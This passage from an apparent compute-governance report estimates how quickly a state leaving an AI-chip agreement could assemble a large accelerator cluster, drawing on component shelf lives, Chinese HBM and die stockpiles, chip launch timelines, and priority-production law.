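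| Build-up film | 12,000 m² | Perhaps 3 to 6 months | No, but Ajinomoto adapts it to each customer |
| Finished substrates | 116,000 | About a year | Yes |
| Interposers | 116,000, on 12,000 wafers | Years (guess) | Yes |
| Ethernet switches | 3,900 | Years (guess) | No |
| Transceivers | 600,000 | Years (guess) | No |
| Transformers | 4 large, 130 small (guess) | Decades (guess) | No |
| Powered halls | 2 buildings, 300 MW | As long as crews maintain them | No, but the cooling must suit the racks |

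Build-up film probably spoils first. Gotro (2018), in *Polymers in Electronic Packaging*, explains that Ajinomoto mixes the resin and its hardener before coating the film, so the film already contains the ingredients for curing. The reaction needs high heat, typically 180 to 190°C for 90 minutes, so the film stays usable at room temperature for a while. Ajinomoto doesn't seem to publish how long. The closest comparison is prepreg, which is glass cloth soaked in a similar part-cured resin. RayPCB's *What Is the Shelf Life of Doosan Prepregs?*, a vendor's page, lists a shelf life of 3 to 6 months under ideal conditions. Prepreg also has a separate, shorter limit for time outside the refrigerator.

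A state could replace its film twice a year, since 12,000 square meters is only a few hours of Ajinomoto's output. Or it could make the film into finished boards, which keep longer. But a late change to the accelerator's contacts could make all 116,000 boards useless, and interposers carry the same risk. A state storing either would do best to copy a proven accelerator without changing its design.

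Moisture is the main threat to finished substrates. They absorb it from the air, and in a soldering oven it can turn to steam and crack them. *Moisture Barrier Bag Before Opening*, from the American chipmaker Microchip, gives a shelf life of 12 months for small computer modules in a sealed dry pack. Substrates probably last about as long, and baking can usually dry out parts stored longer than that.

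HBM stacks have lasted longer than that in practice. In 2026 Epoch AI still counted stockpiled foreign HBM among the supplies of Huawei, China's leading accelerator maker, which had bought most of it before 2025. Old stacks become obsolete because each generation needs its own interface on the logic die, but a state could design its accelerator around the memory it has.

Most of the remaining items are ordinary industrial goods. The figure for transformers assumes each large one carries 100 MW and each small one 2.5 MW, with a few spares. A state could use the switches, transformers and halls for normal cloud computing until it withdrew, so storing them might cost it very little. The switches inside 72-GPU racks are the exception, because they work only with one company's accelerators.

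### Chinese stockpiles of memory and dies

Chinese companies have already built up stocks larger than this. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between December 2, 2024, when the American government announced controls on HBM exports, and December 31, the deadline for full compliance. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values those 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $140 each. At that price, memory for the example cluster would cost about $130 million, although HBM became much more expensive in 2026.

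Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Its Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so the dies were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory was enough for 1.6 million.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 accelerators in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. If the older 910B uses one die and four HBM stacks, Huawei was using about 1.5 million dies and 5.8 million stacks a year. At that rate, 2.9 million dies would last two years and 13 million stacks 27 months. But Huawei had been using both stocks since 2024, and other Chinese designers needed HBM as well. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of the year and the TSMC dies by mid-2026. TrendForce, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Huawei believed its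 HBM would cover a year of production.

At least some of the memory seems to have lasted longer, since Epoch AI still included it in its 2026 estimate. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers could no longer get the chip. A shrinking stockpile could explain this, but so could strong demand.

The Chinese case supports the stockpiling view for about a year, then counts against it. At first, Huawei had plenty of HBM, and logic dies were scarcer. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's chips, was still struggling to increase production, so Huawei would have built far fewer accelerators without the TSMC dies. By 2025, SMIC could make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei didn't have enough HBM to use them all.

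Chinese companies have also stockpiled finished accelerators. They had received at least a million of Nvidia's H20s before the American government banned sales in 2025, according to Asia Times, and analysts expected these to last about a year. That estimate was never tested, because the government soon said it would allow sales again. This is a weaker precedent than the memory stockpiles, because under an agreement on AI chips, inspectors would count finished accelerators first.

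CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, expected American sanctions and bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also been stockpiling network switches. A stockpile of tools is more useful in the long run than a stockpile of parts because the tools can keep making more parts, provided the state can maintain them without the manufacturer's engineers.

### How long a stock lasts

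The more wafers a state produces, the sooner it uses up its other parts. If each logic wafer provides dies for 21 packages and each package takes eight HBM stacks, then:

Months of supply = stacks in stock / (logic wafers per month × 21 × 8)

| Logic wafers a month | Working accelerators a month | 1 million stacks last | 7 million last | 13 million last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18,000 | 6 months | 42 months | 77 months |
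| 3,000 | 54,000 | 2 months | 14 months | 26 months |
| 20,000 | 360,000 | 9 days | 2 months | 4 months |

The middle row is close to Huawei's rate for the 910C in 2025. At 20,000 wafers a month, all the memory Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would last two months. The state would have over 700,000 accelerators by then, and its supply of new memory would limit how many more it could build.

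That supply was small for China. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or about a third of the accelerators Huawei shipped the year before. According to TrendForce, CXMT had started small-scale production of HBM3E by September 2026 and planned to make much more in 2027. Meanwhile, Chinese chip designers were paying several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

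The objection that a stock can't support continued production matters for a state that needs a cluster much larger than 100,000 accelerators, or that expects to replace its accelerators within a few years. A state that wants only one cluster of 100,000 needs 7% as many stacks as China bought, and even CXMT's forecast output would supply them in less than six months.

### How outsiders learn of large purchases

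Outsiders knew about the Chinese buying while it was going on. In August 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* cited an unnamed source who said that the companies had been stockpiling since the start of the year and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. The article appeared four months before the controls, and Samsung's largest shipments came afterward. A stockpile can therefore keep growing after outsiders learn of it, if the sales are still legal.

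Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, which summarizes other outlets' reports, describes how the analysis firm TechInsights later took apart a 910C and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix. A teardown can identify the suppliers only after the buyer has built a product and someone has obtained one, so it would not reveal parts that a state kept in a warehouse until it withdrew from the treaty.

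Suppliers' accounts can give earlier warning. Patel and colleagues report that many key Japanese toolmakers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China as customers there rushed to order equipment. These figures appear in public filings within months, but they don't show which factory got the machines.

Prices are a poor early signal of stockpiling. In September 2026 The Standard reported that Huawei had raised the price of its newest card, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50% in two months, and that a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan to over 110,000 since January. These increases came during a widespread memory shortage, almost two years after the big purchases. Buying for a single cluster would hardly affect prices, since 930,000 stacks are about 0.6% of the HBM that TrendForce expected the industry to ship in 2026.

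Sellers are better placed to notice. CNAS points out that only a handful of companies need raw HBM, because everyone else buys it already packaged with a processor. A new customer for a million stacks would stand out to the three main manufacturers, and to their governments if they asked. Switches, transceivers and transformers have many ordinary buyers, so a large order for them is much weaker evidence of a planned breakout. The documented cases may make stockpiles look easier to detect than they are, since nobody can count the ones that outsiders missed.

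Samsung could ship so much in December 2024 because the American government left four weeks between announcing the controls and fully enforcing them, and the press had been predicting the controls for months. An international agreement would probably have a longer gap between the start of negotiations and the first inspections. Unless inspectors first inventoried HBM and other parts, a state could join the agreement with enough parts for several clusters already in storage.

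## How long new accelerators have taken from first silicon to volume

The ten weeks from finished wafer to finished accelerator apply to a product that already works, on a line that already makes it. A new product takes longer. Nvidia had sent the designs of its Rubin chips to TSMC by August 2025, and customers began paying for production systems about a year later, between August and October 2026. A withdrawing state could face some of the same delays.

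The time from first silicon to volume depends partly on whether delays overlap. Engineers can do planned work in parallel, such as designing a rack while the factory makes the chips, but delays from hidden faults overlap less. Engineers can't find a packaging fault until they have dies to package, or a rack fault until they have enough packages to fill a rack.

Suppose packaging, servers and the network each have a 50% chance of a hidden fault that takes three months to fix. The expected delay is 4.5 months (3 × 0.5 × 3) if the faults surface one after another, and 2.6 months if engineers can find and fix them all at once. With a proven design that cuts each chance to 10%, the expected delays are 0.9 and 0.8 months, so fixing the faults in parallel saves little time.

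### Dates for eight accelerators

In the table, A marks a date based on the maker's announcements, R one that journalists reported, and E one that outside analysts estimated. "Volume" means the first quarter in which sales passed $1 billion or overtook the previous product's. Where there is no such sales figure, it means the analysts' date for large-scale output. A dash marks a missing date.

| Accelerator | Design sent to factory | First silicon | First samples | First paid shipments or rentals | First cluster of 10,000 or more | Volume |
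|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | – | – | – | Oct 2022 (A) | By Nov 2023 (A) | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 (A) |
| AMD MI300X | – | By Jan 2023 (A) | Jul–Sep 2023 (A) | Dec 2023 (A) | By Nov 2024, MI300A version (A) | Apr–Jun 2024 (A) |
| Nvidia Blackwell | – | By Mar 2024 (A) | May–Jul 2024 (A) | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 (A) | By Oct 2025 (E) | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 (A) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | – | – | Dec 2024 (A) | By Jun 2025 (E) | By Jun 2025 (E) |
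| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | – | Sep 2024 (R) | Spring 2025 (R) | – | 2025 (E) |
| Google TPU v7 | – | – | – | Late 2025 (A) | – | 2026 (E) |
| Amazon Trainium3 | – | – | – | Dec 2025 (A) | – | Jul–Dec 2026 (E) |
| Nvidia Rubin | By Aug 2025 (A) | By Nov 2025 (A) | Feb 2026 (A) | Aug–Oct 2026 (A) | – | Aug–Oct 2026 (A) |

The estimates for TPU v7 and Trainium3 come from Chiam and colleagues, who wrote in March 2026, so the Trainium3 date is a forecast. The cluster dates for Blackwell and Trainium2 come from Epoch AI's site records.

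The time from first samples to first sales was three to five months for MI300X, about six for Blackwell, six to eight for Rubin and roughly eight for the 910C. The 910C is the closest of these to a restarted design, because Huawei reportedly built it by putting two dies of an older type in one package. Its slow start is some evidence that reusing a die doesn't save much time, although SMIC's trouble increasing production may explain it instead.

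The cluster dates fall 6 to 13 months after the first sales. They are upper limits, since an operator may have had 10,000 accelerators running long before anyone documented it. Much of the delay probably arose because makers split their early output among many customers, who also had buildings to finish. A state that sent all its accelerators to one site would reach 10,000 much sooner.

### The Blackwell fault of 2024

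In May 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that Blackwell would start shipping in the company's second fiscal quarter, which ended in July, according to Quartz. Nvidia shipped samples that quarter, but at the beginning of August the technology news site The Information reported a design flaw that would delay the product by three months or more. According to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*, SemiAnalysis supported the report two days later.

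Nvidia confirmed part of this at the end of the month. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield," and Huang added that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to The Next Platform (2024). A mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of a chip. Production would now ramp up starting in the fourth fiscal quarter, which began at the end of October.

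Nvidia didn't say what had lowered the yield. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reports that uneven expansion warped the packages of Blackwell, the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L. It also passes on rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the package's silicon bridges and the die's top few wiring layers and solder bumps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* notes that nobody had officially confirmed the warping. TrendForce relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the metal layers were unstable and that Nvidia had fixed them by July without a new tape-out (sending the factory a complete new design).

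The mask change fits a fault in the top wiring layers. A factory makes the transistors first and then adds the wiring from the bottom up, so wafers that haven't reached the top layers can wait for the new masks. Assuming two weeks to make the masks and four to print the last layers (both guesses), plus ten for testing and packaging, corrected accelerators would arrive after 16 weeks. Starting again from blank wafers would take about 25 weeks, assuming a quarter for fabrication. The reported delay of three months or more is much closer to 16 weeks.

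A forum post titled *Why the Blackwell delay?* quotes The Information as calling it highly unusual to find a serious flaw just before mass production. This flaw could have been missed earlier because it only reduced the share of parts that worked. A few dozen working samples might not reveal that, but thousands of packages would. A state with a converted line could likewise build a few good accelerators in its first weeks and then find that most of the next batch failed.

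Nvidia kept producing Blackwell chips at low yields while it fixed the problem, accepting lower profit margins to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4* (2024). A state in a hurry would also accept low yields if it had enough memory chips.

Both the mask and packaging capacity limited volume. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia and TSMC wanted to ramp up to more than a million chips a quarter, but TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity. TSMC was building a new plant and converting older CoWoS-S lines, and the conversion made output rise in uneven jumps.

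### Whether the chip and rack delays added up

The chip fault delayed the production ramp by about one quarter and the planned racks by about one month. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, a newsletter article from September 2024, reports that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks were originally due in early November. The fault pushed the date back to January, but a faster fix than expected brought it forward to the first week of December.

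The chips then arrived roughly as promised. Nvidia had forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell sales for the quarter ending in January 2025, and it reported $11 billion. But faults in the racks delayed rack shipments until the end of March. By Culpium's dates, the chip fault caused a delay of one month, and the rack faults added almost four more.

The four months are counted from a date that the first delay had already pushed back, so the two delays seem to add up, but the figures can't show how much the repairs overlapped. The order in which engineers found the faults is better evidence. In early August, while the chip problem was still holding up production, Patel and colleagues listed overheating, leaks and power-delivery problems in the racks. Server makers were building and testing racks by September. Work on the chips and racks therefore overlapped. But the press was still reporting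 new overheating problems in November, when suppliers had more chips to put into racks. If the corrected chips had come earlier, suppliers could probably have found some of those problems earlier too.

The delay also shows the value of an older product. Nvidia planned to ship more Hopper accelerators in the second half of 2024, and some of its partners offered waiting customers the H200, a Hopper model with more memory. The factories could increase output of a proven design within months, though they were already making it.

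### Two launches that kept to schedule

The H100 launch went more smoothly. In March 2022 Nvidia promised availability from the third quarter, and its partners began shipping systems in October. By the quarter that ended in January 2023, H100 sales had overtaken those of its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia's own H100 server came a few months later, probably because it used a delayed Intel processor. The H100 had one large die and an established type of silicon interposer, and companies put it into eight-GPU servers, whereas Blackwell changed the package, the number of dies and the rack at the same time.

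Rubin also changed a lot, but it came out on time. Huang announced in August 2025 that Rubin's six chips had taped out at TSMC (Ali, 2025, *Nvidia Rubin architecture taped out with six chips at TSMC*), and in November he said he had seen Rubin on the production line (Fudzilla, 2025). Nvidia shipped the first customer samples in late February 2026 and promised production shipments for the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*). In August it forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter ending in October, and actual sales came close to that (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

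By December Nvidia was making more than 1,000 racks (72,000 GPUs) a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. At that rate, supplying a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would take about six weeks, and supplying one of 10,000 would take about four days.

For Rubin, Nvidia kept Blackwell's general rack layout and simplified the trays that had caused trouble. It also tested whole racks early. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a Rubin rack running OpenAI's workloads in Nvidia's laboratory in July, before production shipments began. Engineers could therefore look for rack and software faults while TSMC was still making the chips for customers.

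Shilov reports that the big cloud companies had Rubin running in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell racks. A working training cluster may take longer, since nobody had done a large training run on Blackwell racks by August 2025.

### What fills the months

The first stage is fabrication. Nvidia's Rubin went from tape-out to the production line in about three months, which fits the rule of thumb that making a chip takes a quarter of a year.

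Debugging took up much of the three months between November and the first samples. Engineers package a few dies, check whether each part of the chip works, measure its speed and power, and look for errors that didn't show up in simulation. They can work around many errors in software, but others need a new mask and a second round of wafers.

Qualification starts with the samples. Memory suppliers, server makers and customers each check that their own part works with the new chip. Software teams adapt drivers, compilers and communication libraries, and can do only some of this work on simulators.

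From outside, these months are hard to tell apart from manufacturing time. If Nvidia had started its volume wafers the day it shipped the samples, 13 weeks of fabrication would have given it finished wafers in late May, and ten more weeks for the remaining steps would have given it finished accelerators in early August. With another month for the racks, customers would have received them in early September, which is about when Nvidia did begin shipping. Qualification may therefore have added very little to Rubin's schedule, because it could run while the factory made the chips.

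The rest of the time is spent waiting for customers, who may not have a building ready or may still be installing the previous generation. The maker also has reasons to wait, since it has the old product to sell and plans its launches about a year apart. A government making chips for its own use would not face these delays.

### Restarting a proven design

A state that copies an existing accelerator avoids most of the debugging if it has the masks or the complete design files, and much of the software work if it has the drivers and firmware. It can use the original server design, and it doesn't have to qualify a new type of memory if it has the original type. It can also start every wafer at once without the risk that an undiscovered design error will ruin them all.

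A chip design has to match the factory's manufacturing process. Epoch AI notes that Hopper and Blackwell use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Trainium2 uses a 5 nm process, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm. A factory that had made phone processors on a 3 nm line couldn't use the masks for an H100. Engineers would have to lay out the chip again for the new process and repeat much of the debugging. The original foundry might still have the masks for a chip it once made, so inspectors would have good reason to destroy them when production stopped.

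Even on a matching process, engineers at a newly converted line still have to qualify the packaging, debug the test program and test the finished cluster.

If everything works, the first accelerators arrive in week 10. If they have a packaging fault that engineers can fix by adjusting the line, a second batch takes another eight weeks and arrives in week 18. If the fault needs new masks for the top wiring layers, the second batch takes the 16 weeks estimated above and arrives in week 26, about six months after the first wafers. This should be rare for a proven design. A state can reduce these delays by sending its first few wafers straight through packaging and testing before it commits most of its memory.

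Blackwell production in Arizona is one of the few real cases of a restart on a new line. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that production had started at TSMC's factory there, and celebrated the first finished wafer in October. Six months is twice the rule of thumb for fabrication, even though TSMC already made the same chip in Taiwan. Part of the gap may be due to an early announcement or a late ceremony. Those months come before the period this report measures, which starts with finished wafers. They suggest that a state would need a long time to produce its first wafers, but they don't show how long packaging would take afterwards.

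The H200 example relates more to the later part of the interval between first silicon and volume. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s bound for China when it learned that export licenses were coming. An outside firm could therefore start packaging a proven accelerator at fairly short notice, but Amkor had done this kind of packaging before, and Chiam and colleagues don't say how long it needed.

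### Which launches the record leaves out

Three of the eight accelerators in the table come from Nvidia, which has the most experience and can usually get priority from its suppliers. According to NVIDIA (2026), the Rubin supply chain includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries. A withdrawing state would lose access to many such factories, so Rubin's schedule is close to the best the state could hope for in any step that depends on them.

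Products that fail before volume production are also missing from the record, so they can't lengthen an average. Intel canceled its Rialto Bridge data-center accelerator in 2023 and decided in 2025 not to sell the next one, Falcon Shores. Nvidia also considered an air-cooled rack with 64 Blackwells, which Patel and colleagues judged wouldn't ship. A state that copied a product already sold in large numbers would avoid most of this risk, but one that designed its own accelerator might never get a usable chip.

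Announced dates have a different problem. Companies use them to reassure investors and keep customers from buying elsewhere. Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared Rubin to be in "full production" in January 2026, as Republic World's *Nvidia Announces Full Production of Vera Rubin AI Platform With TSMC Chips* (2026) reports. The first samples left for customers seven weeks later. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia's New Vera Rubin Chips Are in 'Full Production'* took the declaration as a message to investors that the product was on track. On May 31, Nvidia announced that Rubin was ramping into full production, with shipments to follow in the fall.

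Amazon's dates are also hard to interpret. Amazon announced in December 2025 that customers could rent Trainium3, but Chiam and colleagues report that wafers for the main ramp only started in early 2026. Volume came at least seven months after the announcement, but most of that time was ordinary fabrication and packaging.

A vague shipping target can also hide a delay. Fortune (2024) noted that Blackwell's revised date still met Nvidia's earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, but only at the end of that period. The product was late by the more specific forecast Huang gave in May. Something similar may be happening with Nvidia's next rack, Kyber. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang said the company's roadmap was intact but did not address rumors that Kyber had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

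Companies can also choose comparisons that flatter their products. In December 2026 Nvidia introduced a prewired unit of seven Rubin racks and said it would cut deployment from about six months to 14 days at a prepared site, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. Two weeks earlier, Shilov reported that the big cloud companies needed about one month for deployment. Nvidia's six-month figure may apply to less experienced customers or include work on the building. Sales figures are a better guide than either claim, because a company can't normally book revenue until it has delivered the product.

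## Whether a government can skip the queues and keep its suppliers

A government can put its own orders first, which removes most of the queueing time from commercial lead times. But a government that leaves an agreement may lose foreign suppliers, and it can't require companies in another country to prioritize its orders.

### What a priority order does

The best-known priority law is the American Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. A company with such a contract must pass the priority on to its own suppliers, so an order for accelerators would also speed up delivery of the packaging resin. Title III lets the government lend money, promise purchases, and install equipment in private factories.

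The law doesn't let the president take over a plant. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, says Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. The remaining powers under the Defense Production Act need regular renewal and lapsed for part of late 2025. Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in the service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years but set conditions on using Title I. A government determined enough to leave a treaty could probably get the law it needed, so these details matter mainly in the first weeks.

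The 2020 ventilator program shows how fast priority production can go. On March 27, President Trump told his health department to use the Defense Production Act on General Motors, which was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small medical-device company. The department signed a contract on April 8 for 30,000 machines by the end of August. GM delivered the first ones in mid-April from an electronics plant in Indiana and finished around the start of September, averaging about 1,500 a week. The Act's contribution is hard to measure because GM had begun preparing before the president's order.

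Ventec already had a working design, and GM's workers could learn to assemble it quickly. A state is in a similar position if it restarts a proven accelerator on suitable lines, but not if it has never made HBM. China has probably given its memory industry as much priority as any government could. CXMT, its main DRAM maker, began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. In October 2026 only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. More priority wouldn't have raised that yield, because the problem was a lack of skill rather than a wait in a queue.

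A government that is missing tools can put itself first in line at a domestic toolmaker, but it still has to wait for the machines.

### When foreign suppliers leave

If a foreign company stops selling parts, production ends when the stock runs out, but a factory can keep running for a while after a toolmaker stops its service. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools. The report also describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing export-controlled tools in Chinese factories. Without service and spare parts, those tools would degrade and eventually fail.

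Much depends on the speed of that decline. If a factory lost 5% of its remaining capacity each month, which is a guess, it would still make 88% of its full-service output over the first six months, so a first cluster would hardly be affected. After two years, it would have only 29% of its capacity left. Some tools would fail much sooner, as SK hynix's dispute with its bonder supplier suggests. The loss would also be worse for a state that still had to install new lines, because the toolmaker's engineers usually do much of that work.

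China could retaliate by cutting off tungsten, molybdenum or the magnets that foreign toolmakers need. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, according to Akimitsu. These shortages would be slow to affect a first cluster, since they would mostly affect companies that make new tools and components rather than factories already operating.

### Four states compared

The table shows what each state could use on its own territory in late 2026 to build a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. It assumes each state has no stockpile and starts work on its building when it starts its first wafers. "Imports continue" means trade continues under current rules, including the American ban on selling HBM to China. The entries for testers, optics and racks are rough judgments.

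| Step | United States | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | One TSMC factory, plus Intel's | SMIC's 7 nm lines, almost full | Most of the world's most advanced lines | Samsung's advanced lines |
| Packaging | Intel now, Amkor from early 2028 | Several experienced firms | Close to 90% of the advanced kind | Samsung and Amkor, on a much smaller scale |
| HBM | Micron's headquarters, but little DRAM production | CXMT, at 20–30% yield | Some of Micron's factories | SK hynix and Samsung, with 83% of world revenue |
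| Substrates | Very few | Domestic boards and film, less proven | Large board makers using Japanese film | Board makers using Japanese film |
| Testers | Home of Teradyne, a leading maker | Many in use, mostly imported | Many in use, mostly imported | Many in use, mostly imported |
| Optics | Lasers, but little module assembly | Leading module makers, some foreign chips | Some module makers | Few makers |
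| Racks | Assembly plants, many imported parts | Huawei | Leading server makers | Some server assembly |
| Power | Long grid queues, on-site gas | Plentiful | Depends on imported fuel | Depends on imported fuel |
| **Last if imports stop** | HBM (medium confidence) | HBM (medium) | Power if fuel stops, otherwise HBM (low) | Packaging (low) |
| **Last if imports continue** | Building and power (medium) | HBM (medium) | Building and power (medium) | Building and power (low) |

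### The United States

TSMC has one factory producing chips in Arizona and is building three more, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. It has no packaging plant there, so it flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The 5,000 logic wafers for the example cluster weigh about 640 kg, and the flight takes less than a day, so the distance hardly matters. But an American priority order can't force a plant in Taiwan to package the wafers, or force Taiwan to send the accelerators back.

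The American replacement is still more than a year away. In October 2024, TSMC announced a plan to buy packaging and testing from Amkor at a future plant in Peoria, Arizona (TSMC, 2024). A ten-year agreement followed in 2026 (LaPedus, *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*). Amkor expects to start advanced packaging there in early 2028, over three years after the first announcement. A government could shorten this by paying for night shifts and putting the plant first in line for tools, but crews would still have to finish the clean rooms and qualify the process. TSMC has also considered using one of its later Arizona buildings for packaging (TrendForce, *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging*, 2025).

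Intel could help sooner. It opened Fab 9, an advanced packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024. Even if only a tenth of the EMIB-T capacity that analysts expect for 2027 were in the United States, that capacity could package the example cluster's accelerators in five to seven months, provided that engineers had designed them for EMIB-T.

Micron, the US memory maker, had 18% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard. If its share of output was similar, the example cluster would need about ten days of its production. But Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so a US priority order would get HBM quickly only if Taiwan and Japan allowed its export. Micron's first new factory in Idaho was due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and those wafers would still need vias, stacking and testing.

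If imports stopped, HBM would probably be the last component the United States could supply for itself. Intel already has packaging lines in the country, while the Idaho factory would need well over a year to supply finished HBM stacks. Confidence in this ranking is only medium, mainly because of substrates. Nearly all the big makers of high-end substrates are in Asia or Austria, and an American company that had to build a substrate plant without Japanese film or glass cloth might take even longer than the Idaho factory.

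If imports continued, the government could take accelerators that American companies had already ordered, so the building and its power would probably be the last parts ready. Goujon and colleagues expect full grid queues, permits and equipment shortages to limit new American power supply through 2030. A priority order would move the cluster to the front of those queues. The government could also clear out existing data centers, which might take only weeks, so confidence that the building and power would finish last is again medium.

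### Chinese logic and packaging

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry with a 7 nm-class process. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least mid-2028, according to the state-run Global Times (*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

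Much of this is queue time that a government could remove. According to Goujon and colleagues, almost all Chinese 7 nm capacity makes either AI chips or processors for Huawei's phones, so a government could switch the phone lines to AI chips. They estimate that with poor yields and a quarter of that capacity, China could make enough logic dies for 1.2 million Huawei Ascend accelerators in 2027. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, it could make enough for over 6 million. The lower estimate implies a yield of about 20%. At that yield, all the capacity would make enough dies for 4.8 million accelerators a year, or 100,000 in about eight days.

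Huawei has also made its chips easier to manufacture by using smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². In an example Epoch AI gives, a 137 mm² phone chip has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work.

Packaging is a relative strength for China. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades. China can also import most of the bonding machines it needs, and it seems to be buying them. Besi, a Dutch maker of precision bonders, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. It is unclear how many accelerators the Chinese companies could package each month, which is one reason not to rule out packaging as a bottleneck. Chinese substrate film seems plentiful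 enough for one cluster, though less proven than Ajinomoto's.

### CXMT's memory

Chinese HBM has progressed more slowly than CXMT planned. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that the company intended to mass-produce HBM3 that year. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited industry insiders who thought this unlikely because CXMT was still making only enough for samples. The insiders seem to have been right, since in late November Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's newer HBM3E was still in small-scale production.

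Epoch AI was more optimistic about 2026. It estimated that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company, would supply HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators that year. In its model, CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If CXMT had only just begun limited production by then, much of that memory will arrive in 2027 instead.

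The time to supply one cluster depends heavily on CXMT's real capacity. If CXMT fits as much data on a wafer as SK hynix does with HBM3, and a quarter of its output works, then 100,000 accelerators with 96 GB each need about 27,500 wafers. CXMT could start that many in a month at 30,000 wafers a month, but would need five and a half months at 5,000.

CXMT is also building a $2.5 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. The plant would need over a year to make the cluster's 400,000 stacks if a unit is one stack, but could make them in a month if a unit is a wafer. A unit is probably a wafer, because the plant is so expensive and 30,000 matches the capacity in Epoch AI's model.

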